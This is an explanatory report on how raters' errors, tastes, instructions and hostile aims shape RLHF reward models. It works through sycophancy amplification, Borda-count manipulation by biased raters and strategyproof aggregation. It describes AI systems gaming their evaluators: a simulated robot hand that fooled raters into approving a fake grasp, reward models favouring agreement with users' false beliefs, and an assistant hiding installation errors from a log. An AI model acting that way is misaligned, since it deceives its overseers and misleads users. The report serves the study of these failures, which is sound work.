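# How evaluators' biases and aims enter the reward signals that train AI systems

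## How a person's rating becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers use it mainly on large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Training on prediction alone gives a model wide knowledge but doesn't train it specifically to answer questions well, and the model will continue a false or abusive passage as readily as a sound one. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Papers call these people labellers, annotators or evaluators; this report calls them all raters. In some pipelines, a second AI model does the rating instead.

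A rater may prefer a false answer to an accurate one because they missed the error, because the false answer is more pleasant to read, because their employer cares more about sales than accuracy, or because they want to deceive people. All of these preferences enter the model's training in the same way.

### From answers to scores

OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, a family of models built from its earlier GPT-3, shows the standard sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate; the data for this stage covered about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the request that a user types). The model then wrote several answers to the same prompt and the contractors ranked them, over about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI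 used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would pick. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.

In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This stage uses the reward model's scores instead of human labels because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. Developers can collect new rankings as the language model changes, but most of InstructGPT's rankings were of answers from the imitation stage. The reward model therefore often scored answers from a language model that had changed from the version the contractors had mostly judged.

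Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained partly on human ratings, to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on material in the prompt, InstructGPT also made things up less often, 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on ratings can make a model more or less truthful, depending on what the raters prefer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Models can also be trained on users' thumbs-up votes, which rate a single answer instead of comparing two. OpenAI had added such votes to ChatGPT's training before an update that it withdrew in 2025.

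### The Bradley–Terry model

A ranking gives an order, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it in the work that gave RLHF its present shape. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is

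P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding ten to both doesn't change the chance that a rater prefers one answer. By the formula, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 100 raters see the same two answers and 60 choose B while 40 choose A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the score difference is ln 1.5, about 0.41. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90:10 split gives about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, a 60:40 preference is a gap of about 70 points.

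Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For the 100 raters above, the best fit predicts 60%.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people keep making some mistakes however obvious the better option is. A 60:40 split then implies a slightly larger difference in score, about 0.45, since some of the dissent is now treated as error. These random errors do limited harm. If everyone would choose the accurate answer except when answering at random, it still gets more than half the votes and the higher score.

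A tendency that raters share can lead most of them to prefer the false answer, and collecting more ratings then only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong order. The formula does not distinguish shared tendencies from random errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same equation without assuming any knowledge of the rater's systematic biases, and acknowledges that this could lead to poor inferences about what the rater prefers.

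### Two replies and four raters

Suppose a user asks whether studies have proven that a supplement prevents colds. Reply A accurately says that no trial shows it, while Reply B falsely says that studies prove it. Four raters compare the replies, and all of them choose B.

| Route | Why this rater chooses B | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Does not know the facts | The trial record, and time to read it |
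| Taste | Finds B friendlier | An accurate reply in the same tone |
| Instructed aim | Has orders to reward replies that keep customers | Different orders |
| Hostile aim | Sells the supplement | Probably nothing the developer can offer |

The database now holds four identical entries: B preferred to A. If the reward model were trained on these alone, it would keep widening the gap between the two scores for as long as training ran, because no finite gap fits a unanimous vote best. In practice, the gap stays finite because the model must also fit thousands of other comparisons and developers usually penalise extreme values. The gap has the same direction whichever of the four raters supplied the entry. A reward model learns patterns across many pairs, so if confident claims of proof keep winning, it may score them highly in answers about vitamins and mattresses as well as colds. How much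 further the language model then moves towards such claims depends on how hard the last stage of training pushes for high scores.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities involved in turning a person's rating into a training signal. Treating them as one causes much confusion.

The target reward is the score that a fully informed judge with unlimited time would give. When the goal is accuracy, that score depends on whether the answer is correct, so reply A gets the higher reward. Establishing the target reward takes a lot of work. For the reading-comprehension questions in Wen and colleagues' experiments, it took panels of three to five people working without a time limit.

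The second quantity is what raters actually say. Raters work under time pressure, take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when those answers are assertive, flattering or long.

The reward model's score imitates those ratings, so it repeats their faults and can add its own. Wen and colleagues give the example of a system trained against a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The system learned to write long answers of lower quality. They class this as a failure that misled nobody, because a reader could still see the problem even though the score went up. The supplement case is worse because the fault lies in the ratings, and a person checking the result may well approve it again.

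Wen and colleagues also compared human judgement, the training reward and actual correctness on a programming task, where a computer can check the answer. Students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. A correct program had to pass every one of a set of tests, 34 on average, but in a pilot study the students wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded programs in training for passing the two easiest tests, as a crude stand-in for the students' judgement. This stand-in correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one student's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49.

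The difference between 0.59 and 0.49 is modest, and the researchers designed the stand-in by hand after watching the students, so the comparison doesn't test what a reward model would learn on its own. Still, the students' verdicts were somewhat closer to a shortcut than to the truth, even though the students were paid more for judging correctly. The supplement question has no set of tests that could be run to check the answer.

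### Which ratings count as biased

The rater told to keep customers has understood the task and carried it out, so it is hard to say whether the rating is biased. That depends on what the developer wanted from raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers seldom make this clear, even to themselves. He distinguishes three roles for raters.

Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. A rating is wrong when the developer would have chosen differently, and the developer can freely overrule it. Under the evidence model, a rating gives the developer evidence about the world (is this dosage correct?) or about what a community thinks (would most people find this offensive?). A rating is wrong when it is inaccurate, and a developer who ignores a competent rater makes a mistake. Under the authority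 model, raters decide because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, a random or representative group whose verdict binds the developer, within reason, even where no independent standard can establish that the verdict is correct. Bias would then lie mostly in how the developer picked the panel.

The four raters fare differently under each model. If the developer wrote the customer-retention rule, the rater who follows it is doing the job correctly under the extension model, but the rating is useless as evidence about colds. The vote of the rater who likes B's tone would be legitimate if the question were how friendly the system should sound. The uninformed rater fails both as a witness and as an extension of any developer who wanted accuracy. Even the seller is somewhat hard to exclude under the authority model, because a random sample of the public will include people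 with something to sell. Coyne would presumably reply that authority belongs to the representative group, never to a lone rater, and that the group's discretion has limits.

He chooses among the models by looking at the question the rater has to answer. When the correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes, as with medication dosages, he thinks raters should serve as evidence about the facts. Matters of style can follow the developer's wishes. For political controversies, such as whether a system should take a stance on a disputed election or decline to answer, he favours authority. On this view, the supplement question is factual, so the trial record sets the standard and all four choices of B count as wrong, including the obedient one.

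A single choice between A and B doesn't separate a rater's judgement of fact from their judgement of tone. Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. He admits that this takes more computation and leaves open how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict. A developer that wants one score still has to decide how to weigh friendliness against truth, and in most current pipelines that decision is implicit.

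Published practice is mixed. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they were inclined to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time on test items. This treats raters as an extension of the researchers' own judgment. Yet their instructions also asked raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that this leaves a rater unsure whether to report company policy, a personal view or the community's. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating ratings as evidence rather than as an extension of the researchers' judgment.

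The choice of model also determines which quality checks make sense. Many developers measure how often raters agree, which is a fair sign of quality if raters are independent witnesses to a fact. But raters who share a bias can also agree perfectly. Combining votes has the same weakness. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites in support of majority voting on factual questions, holds that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five raters is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time. If a persuasive false answer lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, and adding more raters lowers it further.

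### Training by hand, 2001 to 2017

Using a person's approval as the reward began with much simpler systems. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) described a software agent in LambdaMOO, an online chat community. The agent learned which actions to take from 3,171 rewards and punishments that 254 users gave it over five months. Systems like this generally treated a person's reward like any other reward signal, such as points in a game.

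Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested that assumption. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by using a mouse to send it positive or negative messages of varying strength. All but one succeeded, but they did not use the messages in the way the learning algorithm was designed to interpret them. On average 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most participants already favored positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing much right. In interviews, some participants said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. The researchers also suspected that people stopped sending negative messages because the robot showed no reaction to them.

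Fifteen of the 18 raters rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it sat on the shelf, apparently to hint at what Sophie should pick up next. The instructions had told them that messages were feedback, and the algorithm treated each one as a judgment of what had just happened. The study was small and its robot simple. Still, its raters were sincere and well-meaning, and they used the reward channel for purposes its designers had not planned.

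In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had an agent learn a model of its trainer's rewards, as later pipelines do, and then choose whichever action the model predicted the trainer would reward most. Playing Tetris, the agent cleared about 66 lines a game by its third game, when the self-taught programs they compared it with were clearing five or none. Some of those programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, while the human-taught agent peaked at 66. Knox and Stone acknowledged the tradeoff: "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." In the terms used above, they had set the target reward equal to the rating.

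In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the approach practical for much harder tasks. Raters watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds, while a neural network learned to predict their choices. The agents' reward came from this network, and the raters judged less than 1% of what the agents did. According to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, half an hour of judgements from a non-expert was sometimes enough. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick by hand, and thought the resulting backflip was less elegant.

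The same project produced an early and still much-cited case of a system that satisfied its raters without doing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the raters to be holding it. They approved these clips, and training reinforced the behavior. Nobody had rewarded deception on purpose, and nothing suggests that the robot knew people were watching. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

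*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later post about a paper on this problem, draws the general lesson from the hand example that RLHF can push a system towards bad behavior that looks better to the evaluator than it is. The hand example belongs to error, one of the four routes, and the white lines worked because the raters wanted to know whether the robot had the object.

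## What theory predicts when ratings favour a less accurate answer

Ratings affect a system's behaviour through the last stage of training, which can turn a small preference for a false reply into a large change in what the system tells users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the size of this change in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys, but their mathematics applies to any behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't show. It therefore also covers the claim that studies prove a supplement prevents colds.

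Suppose that, before any training on ratings, a system gives the false reply B to 30% of the people who ask about the supplement and the accurate reply A to the other 70%. Suppose also that 60 of 100 raters choose B over A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B's score is then 0.41 higher than A's. The reward gap is the average score of the false replies minus the average score of the accurate ones, so with one reply of each kind it is 0.41.

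### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Shapira and colleagues treat the last stage of RLHF as a compromise between a high average score and closeness to the original system. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the trained system's probabilities move away from the original ones. Training maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the original system.

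The number β sets the optimisation pressure. When β is near zero, the KL term dominates and the system hardly moves. When β is large, the score dominates. For any β, the best compromise has a known form:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z.

Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β × score), then divides the result by Z, the average of those multipliers across the original system's replies, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

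If A has a score of 0 and B a score of 0.41, then at β = 1 A's multiplier is 1 and B's is exp(0.41), or about 1.5, which matches the raters' 60-to-40 odds in favour of B. B's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.45 while A's stays at 0.70, so B's share becomes 0.45/1.15, or about 39%. At β = 5, B's multiplier is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and its share is 76%. The system then gives A, the accurate reply, to fewer than one user in four, although two in five raters prefer it.

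The same formula shows when any behaviour becomes more common. Let g equal 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. The average of g after training is the old average of g × exp(β × score), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

change in the behaviour's frequency = Cov(g, exp(β × score)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the original system's replies. Since Z is always positive, the behaviour becomes more common if and only if it covaries positively with the multiplier. For a yes-or-no behaviour that the original system shows with probability p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average multiplier of replies with the behaviour and the average multiplier of replies without it. In the supplement case at β = 1, that gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1)/1.15, or about 0.09, which is the rise from 30% to 39%.

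The factor p(1 − p) is small when a system rarely gives the false reply, so moderate pressure makes that reply only slightly more common. Shapira and colleagues say that confidence in the right answer "effectively eliminates" the effect, which holds under moderate pressure. If the original system gave reply B only 1% of the time, then with the same raters its share would be 1.5% at β = 1 and about 7% at β = 5. But at β = 20 it would be 97%, so confidence delays the effect more than it removes it.

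Under weak pressure, the multiplier exp(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, and the change in the false reply's probability is close to β × p(1 − p) × reward gap. Since β and p(1 − p) are positive, the sign of the reward gap determines whether the false reply becomes more or less likely.

The reward gap comes from comparisons between a false reply and an accurate one, since comparing two false replies only ranks them against each other. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap equals the average, over all such mixed pairs, of the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose the false reply. Shapira and colleagues treat this average as the measure of bias in the ratings. Because the bias favours whatever the user already believes, a balanced set of users doesn't cancel it. A data set with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users can still reward agreement with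 both.

### Choosing the best of several replies

Developers can also apply a reward model without further training through best-of-N selection, which draws N replies from the original system and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this multiplies the probability of each reply by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the original system's replies that score no higher. This formula describes the selection itself, whereas their formula for training describes an ideal that real training only approaches.

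If all replies of a kind score alike and the false ones score higher, best-of-N returns a false reply whenever at least one of the N is false. With four draws from a system that is wrong 30% of the time, that happens in 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of cases. With 16 draws it happens in over 99%. The same arithmetic gives the false share for other levels of preference:

| Raters choosing the false reply | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 5 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
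|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 31% | 34% | 76% | over 99% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 76% | 76% | over 99% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 50% | 97% | 76% | over 99% |

A 51:49 split in favour of the less accurate answer has little effect in training at these optimisation pressures. Under best-of-N, it is as harmful as a 70:30 split, because selection depends only on which reply scores higher, not on the margin. Real replies of the same kind vary in score, so the harm from best-of-N increases more gradually as the split widens.

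The table also shows how RLHF can improve accuracy. When 60% of raters choose the accurate reply, the same process lowers the share of false replies from 30% to 5% at β = 5.

### Why a majority is not enough

When there are many different replies, the false reply doesn't always gain when most raters prefer it, because the reward gap averages log-odds and a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins.

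Suppose that 90% of the system's false replies are polished and beat the accurate reply 60% of the time. The other 10% add that the supplement cures baldness, and lose 99% of the time. False replies then win 54% of their comparisons with the accurate reply. The polished ones score 0.41 above it and the absurd ones 4.60 below it, so the average reward gap is −0.09 even though false replies win most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that false replies can win any share of these comparisons below 100% and still have the lower average score.

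The negative gap gives little protection here. Very weak training reduces false replies by removing the baldness claims, but the false share is back where it started by β of about 0.1. At β = 1 it is 37%, and almost all of those false replies are polished. A higher β gives more weight to the best-scoring replies of each kind, so the average matters less. This can also help accuracy. Suppose every false reply scores 1, while nine in ten accurate replies score 0 and the tenth, exceptionally well written, scores 3. False replies score higher on average, and their share rises from 30% to 34% at β = 0.5. By β = 2 the well-written accurate replies make up most of the output, and the false share is 7%.

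Exceptions like the baldness one also need near-unanimous rejections, which are rare in real data if raters sometimes make mistakes. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, no reply can lose by more than 95:5. Capping the baldness replies' losses at that level makes the gap in the example slightly positive, at about 0.07. The majority preference is therefore a fair first guess at the gap's sign, though it can be wrong.

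Raters' preferences may also form a circle that no set of scores can represent. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two false and two accurate replies, in which raters prefer one false reply to accurate reply A by 98:2, A to accurate reply B by 94:6, and B to that false reply by 64:36. The raters' average log-odds favour the false replies by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores them 0.07 lower than the accurate ones.

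When the reward model misfits raters' preferences more mildly, and all actual and modelled preferences between a true and a false reply lie between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error in the model's predictions can reduce the reward gap between the replies by up to 0.11. If raters prefer the false reply 60:40, it is therefore certain to get the higher reward only while the average error stays below about 3.6 points.

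### How few biased raters it takes

The 60% assumed so far can also come from a minority of raters who always choose the false reply, for instance because an employer told them to. Suppose honest raters, who sometimes miss the error, choose the false reply 30% of the time. If a share q of all raters always chooses it, the total is 0.3(1 − q) + q, which reaches one half when q is about 29%. Above that share, training rewards the false reply, even though most of the remaining raters choose correctly.

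The threshold is at most half of all raters, and it falls as the honest raters become less accurate. If they choose the false reply 10% of the time, the biased group has to make up 44% of raters. If they choose it 45% of the time, which is close to guessing, 9% is enough.

Below the threshold, biased raters still weaken the correction. With honest raters alone, training at β = 5 cuts the share of false replies from 30% to 0.6%. If one rater in ten always chooses the false reply, the share falls only to 2.9%.

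These shares count only the comparisons that bear on the question. If replies about supplements make up 1% of a data set, a group that supplies 29% of those ratings has supplied about 0.3% of the whole. Someone trying to poison the data can concentrate on one topic. But a reward model also learns from related topics, so thousands of sound ratings about vitamins may pull the supplement score back towards the accurate answer. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out any spillover between topics.

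### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models have a positive gap. They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user. In one version the user suggested a wrong answer. For example, after asking whether muscle turns into fat, the user added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In another the user challenged the system's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies.

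On 30–40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenge. On the remaining 60–70%, the reward favoured correcting the user, so weak training would make replies to the typical prompt less sycophantic. But users can't learn from the system which kind of prompt they have written.

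The 30–40% figure is approximate. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. A reward model that scores confident, encouraging prose highly would show a gap even if it didn't reward agreement. Some prompts also didn't involve a false belief. One asks for the system's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one template the user suggests the correct answer.

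The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of selection. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, drew N replies to each prompt from a language model not yet trained on ratings, and kept the reply with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. They had measured the gap on replies from other models, so the prediction carried over to new replies. Because the same reward model measured the gap and scored the new replies, the test confirms the mechanism but does not show how strong it is in a deployed system.

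They also compared the same language model with a version that had gone through PPO, and found the PPO version more sycophantic overall. If most prompts have a negative gap, overall sycophancy should rise only if it rose more on the minority of prompts with positive gaps than it fell on the majority, or if the high-scoring tail behaved differently from the average. The formula allows both, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to tell which happened.

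### A penalty on agreement

Since the amplification comes from the reward gap, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting the gap's effect from the reward. When a user's message conveys a false belief, the corrected score of an agreeing reply is its old score minus a penalty λ. They ask for the system that is closest to the ordinary result of RLHF among all those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original did, and prove that exactly one such system exists. For a yes-or-no measure of agreement, the penalty that produces it is

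λ = (1/β) × ln(average multiplier of agreeing replies / average multiplier of correcting replies),

or zero if that number is negative. In the supplement example, treating B as the reply that agrees with the user, the ratio is 1.5 to the power β, so λ is ln 1.5, about 0.41, whatever the pressure. The penalty brings B's score level with A's, and the false share stays at 30%.

The penalty can only hold the figure at 30%, because it stops training from adding errors but doesn't remove those the original system already makes. It also needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by implication or selective emphasis. The researchers warn that training against an imperfect detector could teach a system to exploit its mistakes. The paper gives less attention to another requirement, which is that someone or something must know when the user's belief is false, since the penalty applies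 only then. A developer can look up the answer to a trivia question, but judging a belief about a contested medical question takes the same knowledge that the raters lacked.

A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. It keeps average sycophancy unchanged, but sycophancy can still rise or fall on individual prompts. With a shared penalty of 0.41, a prompt on which raters prefer the false reply 70:30 still has a gap of 0.44 in favour of that reply, so sycophancy on that prompt still increases. The researchers did not test the correction, but they cite experiments by others in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

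The researchers also suggest that some of the bias arises because raters may choose an agreeing reply when it is kinder to the user or when they hold the same false belief. Shared false beliefs should be most common when raters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. The researchers therefore conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings by other people. Users' thumbs-up votes are the clearest example of such ratings, because the person voting is always the person who asked. The paper does not test this conjecture, but a simple test would have both the prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of replies, then compare the reward gaps.

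These results describe a limiting case. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any reply, and training that reaches the best compromise exactly. Real reward models learn from finite data and pick up quirks that no rater shares, and PPO stops short of the optimum. The formulas are a good guide to the direction in which a shared preference pushes, but the percentages in the supplement example shouldn't be read as forecasts about a particular product.

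### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model doesn't receive the rater's income, employer, instructions or mood, even when these decided the rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. The four raters' different reasons for choosing the false reply about colds are an example.

In their example, none of the ratings are false. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most customers but deprives the low-income minority of information they badly need.

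Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons cover all pairs equally, fitting Bradley–Terry scores ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that, in their version, gives each option its average chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each option's predicted wins, added up over all rivals, must equal its actual wins, apart from a small adjustment for the penalty on large scores. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

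With two replies, the Borda count picks the same winner as a majority vote. With three it can differ, and it gives raters a reason to lie about their rankings. Suppose raters compare the accurate reply A, the false reply B and a rambling reply C that answers nothing. 60% of them rank A over B over C, while the other 40%, who sell the supplement, rank B over A over C. Each reply's score is the share of raters who prefer it to one rival plus the share who prefer it to the other. A scores 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 and B scores 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so A wins.

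Now the sellers report B over C over A. A still beats B with 60% of raters, but it now beats C with only 60% too, so its total falls to 1.2. B keeps its 1.4 and wins, although 60% of raters still choose A over B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted without a penalty on large scores would put B about 0.3 above A, which implies that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

The sellers honestly reported that they prefer B to A, which was the comparison they cared about. They lied only in rating a rambling non-answer above the accurate reply. An auditor who looked only at comparisons between A and B would find nothing strange. A test item that pairs a sound answer with an obviously useless one would catch them, at least until they learned to recognise test items.

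The manoeuvre may also be hard to carry out, because the sellers must know that replies like C are in the pool, and enough raters must compare C with A for the lie to matter. If the system rarely produces rambling replies, few such comparisons exist, and real pipelines don't sample all pairs equally.

Even when all raters are honest, their comparisons can't show how much a preference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare a case in which half the population gains 3 from an option and half loses 1 with a case in which half gains 1 and half loses 3. The option raises average welfare in the first case and lowers it in the second, but raters split 50:50 in both, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish the cases. Likewise, an uninformed rater who would be harmed by believing a less accurate answer casts the same vote for it as a rater who merely likes its tone.

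Mixed aims also show up in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the resulting reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a system into giving a harmful reply. Each test offered the model one harmful reply and one safe one:

| Ratings used to fit the reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
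|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Mixing the aims without labels produced a compromise that matched neither group of ratings. The researchers' alternative gives each reply a range of possible scores, which is wider where ratings conflict for reasons missing from the data. Judging replies by the bottom of that range cut the 25.1% figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while agreement on helpfulness fell by two points. The researchers scored ready-made replies and didn't train a chatbot on the result. The method can also flag that something unrecorded is influencing the ratings, but it doesn't show whose ratings to trust.

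### Rules that resist manipulation

If the Borda count rewards lying, a developer might look for a rule that doesn't. Condorcet proposed choosing the option that beats every other option head to head. In the supplement case this rule picks A whatever the sellers report, because 60% of raters rank A first. A reply that more than half the raters rank first wins every head-to-head comparison, however the other raters vote.

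Condorcet's rule does not always pick a winner. Suppose 40% of raters rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. A beats B 65:35, B beats C 75:25, and C beats A 60:40, so no reply beats all the others. If the developer breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest win, C's over A, then A wins. The 35% who rank A last can prevent this by falsely ranking C above B. C then beats both rivals 60:40, and they get their second choice instead of their last. The rule also doesn't account for how much a preference matters, so the low-income students in the college example would lose again.

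The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if no voter can ever gain by lying under a voting rule, the rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) carried this result over to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a system they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

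They began with two methods that other researchers had designed for raters with diverse preferences and showed that neither is strategyproof. For one of them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the resulting system almost as bad as possible. Much as the sellers lied about C, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature of the replies that nobody cares about, and so gains influence over the features that matter.

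They then showed that, with k raters, any strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best system would. For a panel of 40, the size of OpenAI's InstructGPT group, that is 2.5%. Following one fixed rater fails when all the others want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options fails when both are worthless. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from requiring the method to be strategyproof. Actual panels may agree far more than the worst case assumes, but a developer who wants a guarantee can't rely on that.

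Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive for raters to lie and use a median. Their method fits a separate reward model for each rater, takes the median of the raters' weights on each feature of a reply, and picks the system that does best under a cautious estimate of that median. Suppose five raters' weights on friendliness are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the average and the median are both 3. If the last rater reports 100 instead, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3.

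The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and it must be possible to adjust each feature of the system's behaviour independently of the others, for instance making it friendlier without making it less accurate. The raters' comparisons must also cover the range of possible behaviour well. The bound on the method's shortfall shrinks as raters join only if the number of comparisons per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters.

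A harder limit for accuracy is that strategyproof methods protect only against raters who misreport what they want. The seller of the supplement really does want people to believe that it works, so even a truthful report favours the false reply, and a median can outvote it only if most raters want something else. Uninformed raters who sincerely believe B and raters under orders to reward sales can also make the false reply win if there are enough of them. The theorems of Kleine Buening and colleagues are about the raters' average satisfaction, which can be high even when the chosen answer about colds is wrong.

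*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of systems that learn rules for collective decisions, describes auctions that designers train with a penalty whenever a bidder could gain by lying. The training program has to search for profitable lies, and if a weak search misses some, the auction looks safe until someone searches harder. An and Du list resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems. They also note that RLHF designers have in effect adopted the Borda count, even when they meant to take no position on how to combine preferences.

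### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters discussed so far could read the whole reply. When a system also searches the web, runs commands or edits files, raters usually see only a report or a log of what it did. The robot hand that seemed to hold an object was an early case of this partial view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the general theory for a rater who is honest, knows what they want and reasons carefully about what they can see.

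In this model the rater sees only part of the work, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the rating as a judgement of what did happen, so with unlimited data it trains the system to maximise how good the work looks to the rater.

In the paper's example, an assistant installs software while the rater reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. As an illustration, suppose the installation succeeds half the time and success is worth +5. A failure is worth −4 if the errors are visible and −6 if they are hidden, because nobody knows to fix it. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. The average is 0.5 with visible errors and −0.5 with hidden ones, so the assistant should leave the errors visible.

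The rater can't see this difference directly. A successful installation looks the same either way, while a hidden failure leaves the log empty, as if the assistant had never tried. If the rater thinks the two explanations of an empty log are equally likely, they value it at −3. Hiding errors then gets an average rating of (5 − 3)/2 = 1, against 0.5 for the honest log, so training favours hiding, even though the rater has reasoned correctly and would be appalled by the result. In this example, training stops favouring hiding only if the rater suspects a hidden failure behind more than two in three empty logs.

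The paper calls this deceptive inflation. The system's work looks better than a reference system's, and the rater overestimates its value by more on average. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. For example, an assistant might print pages of unwanted detail to prove that it installed something. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan next week's.

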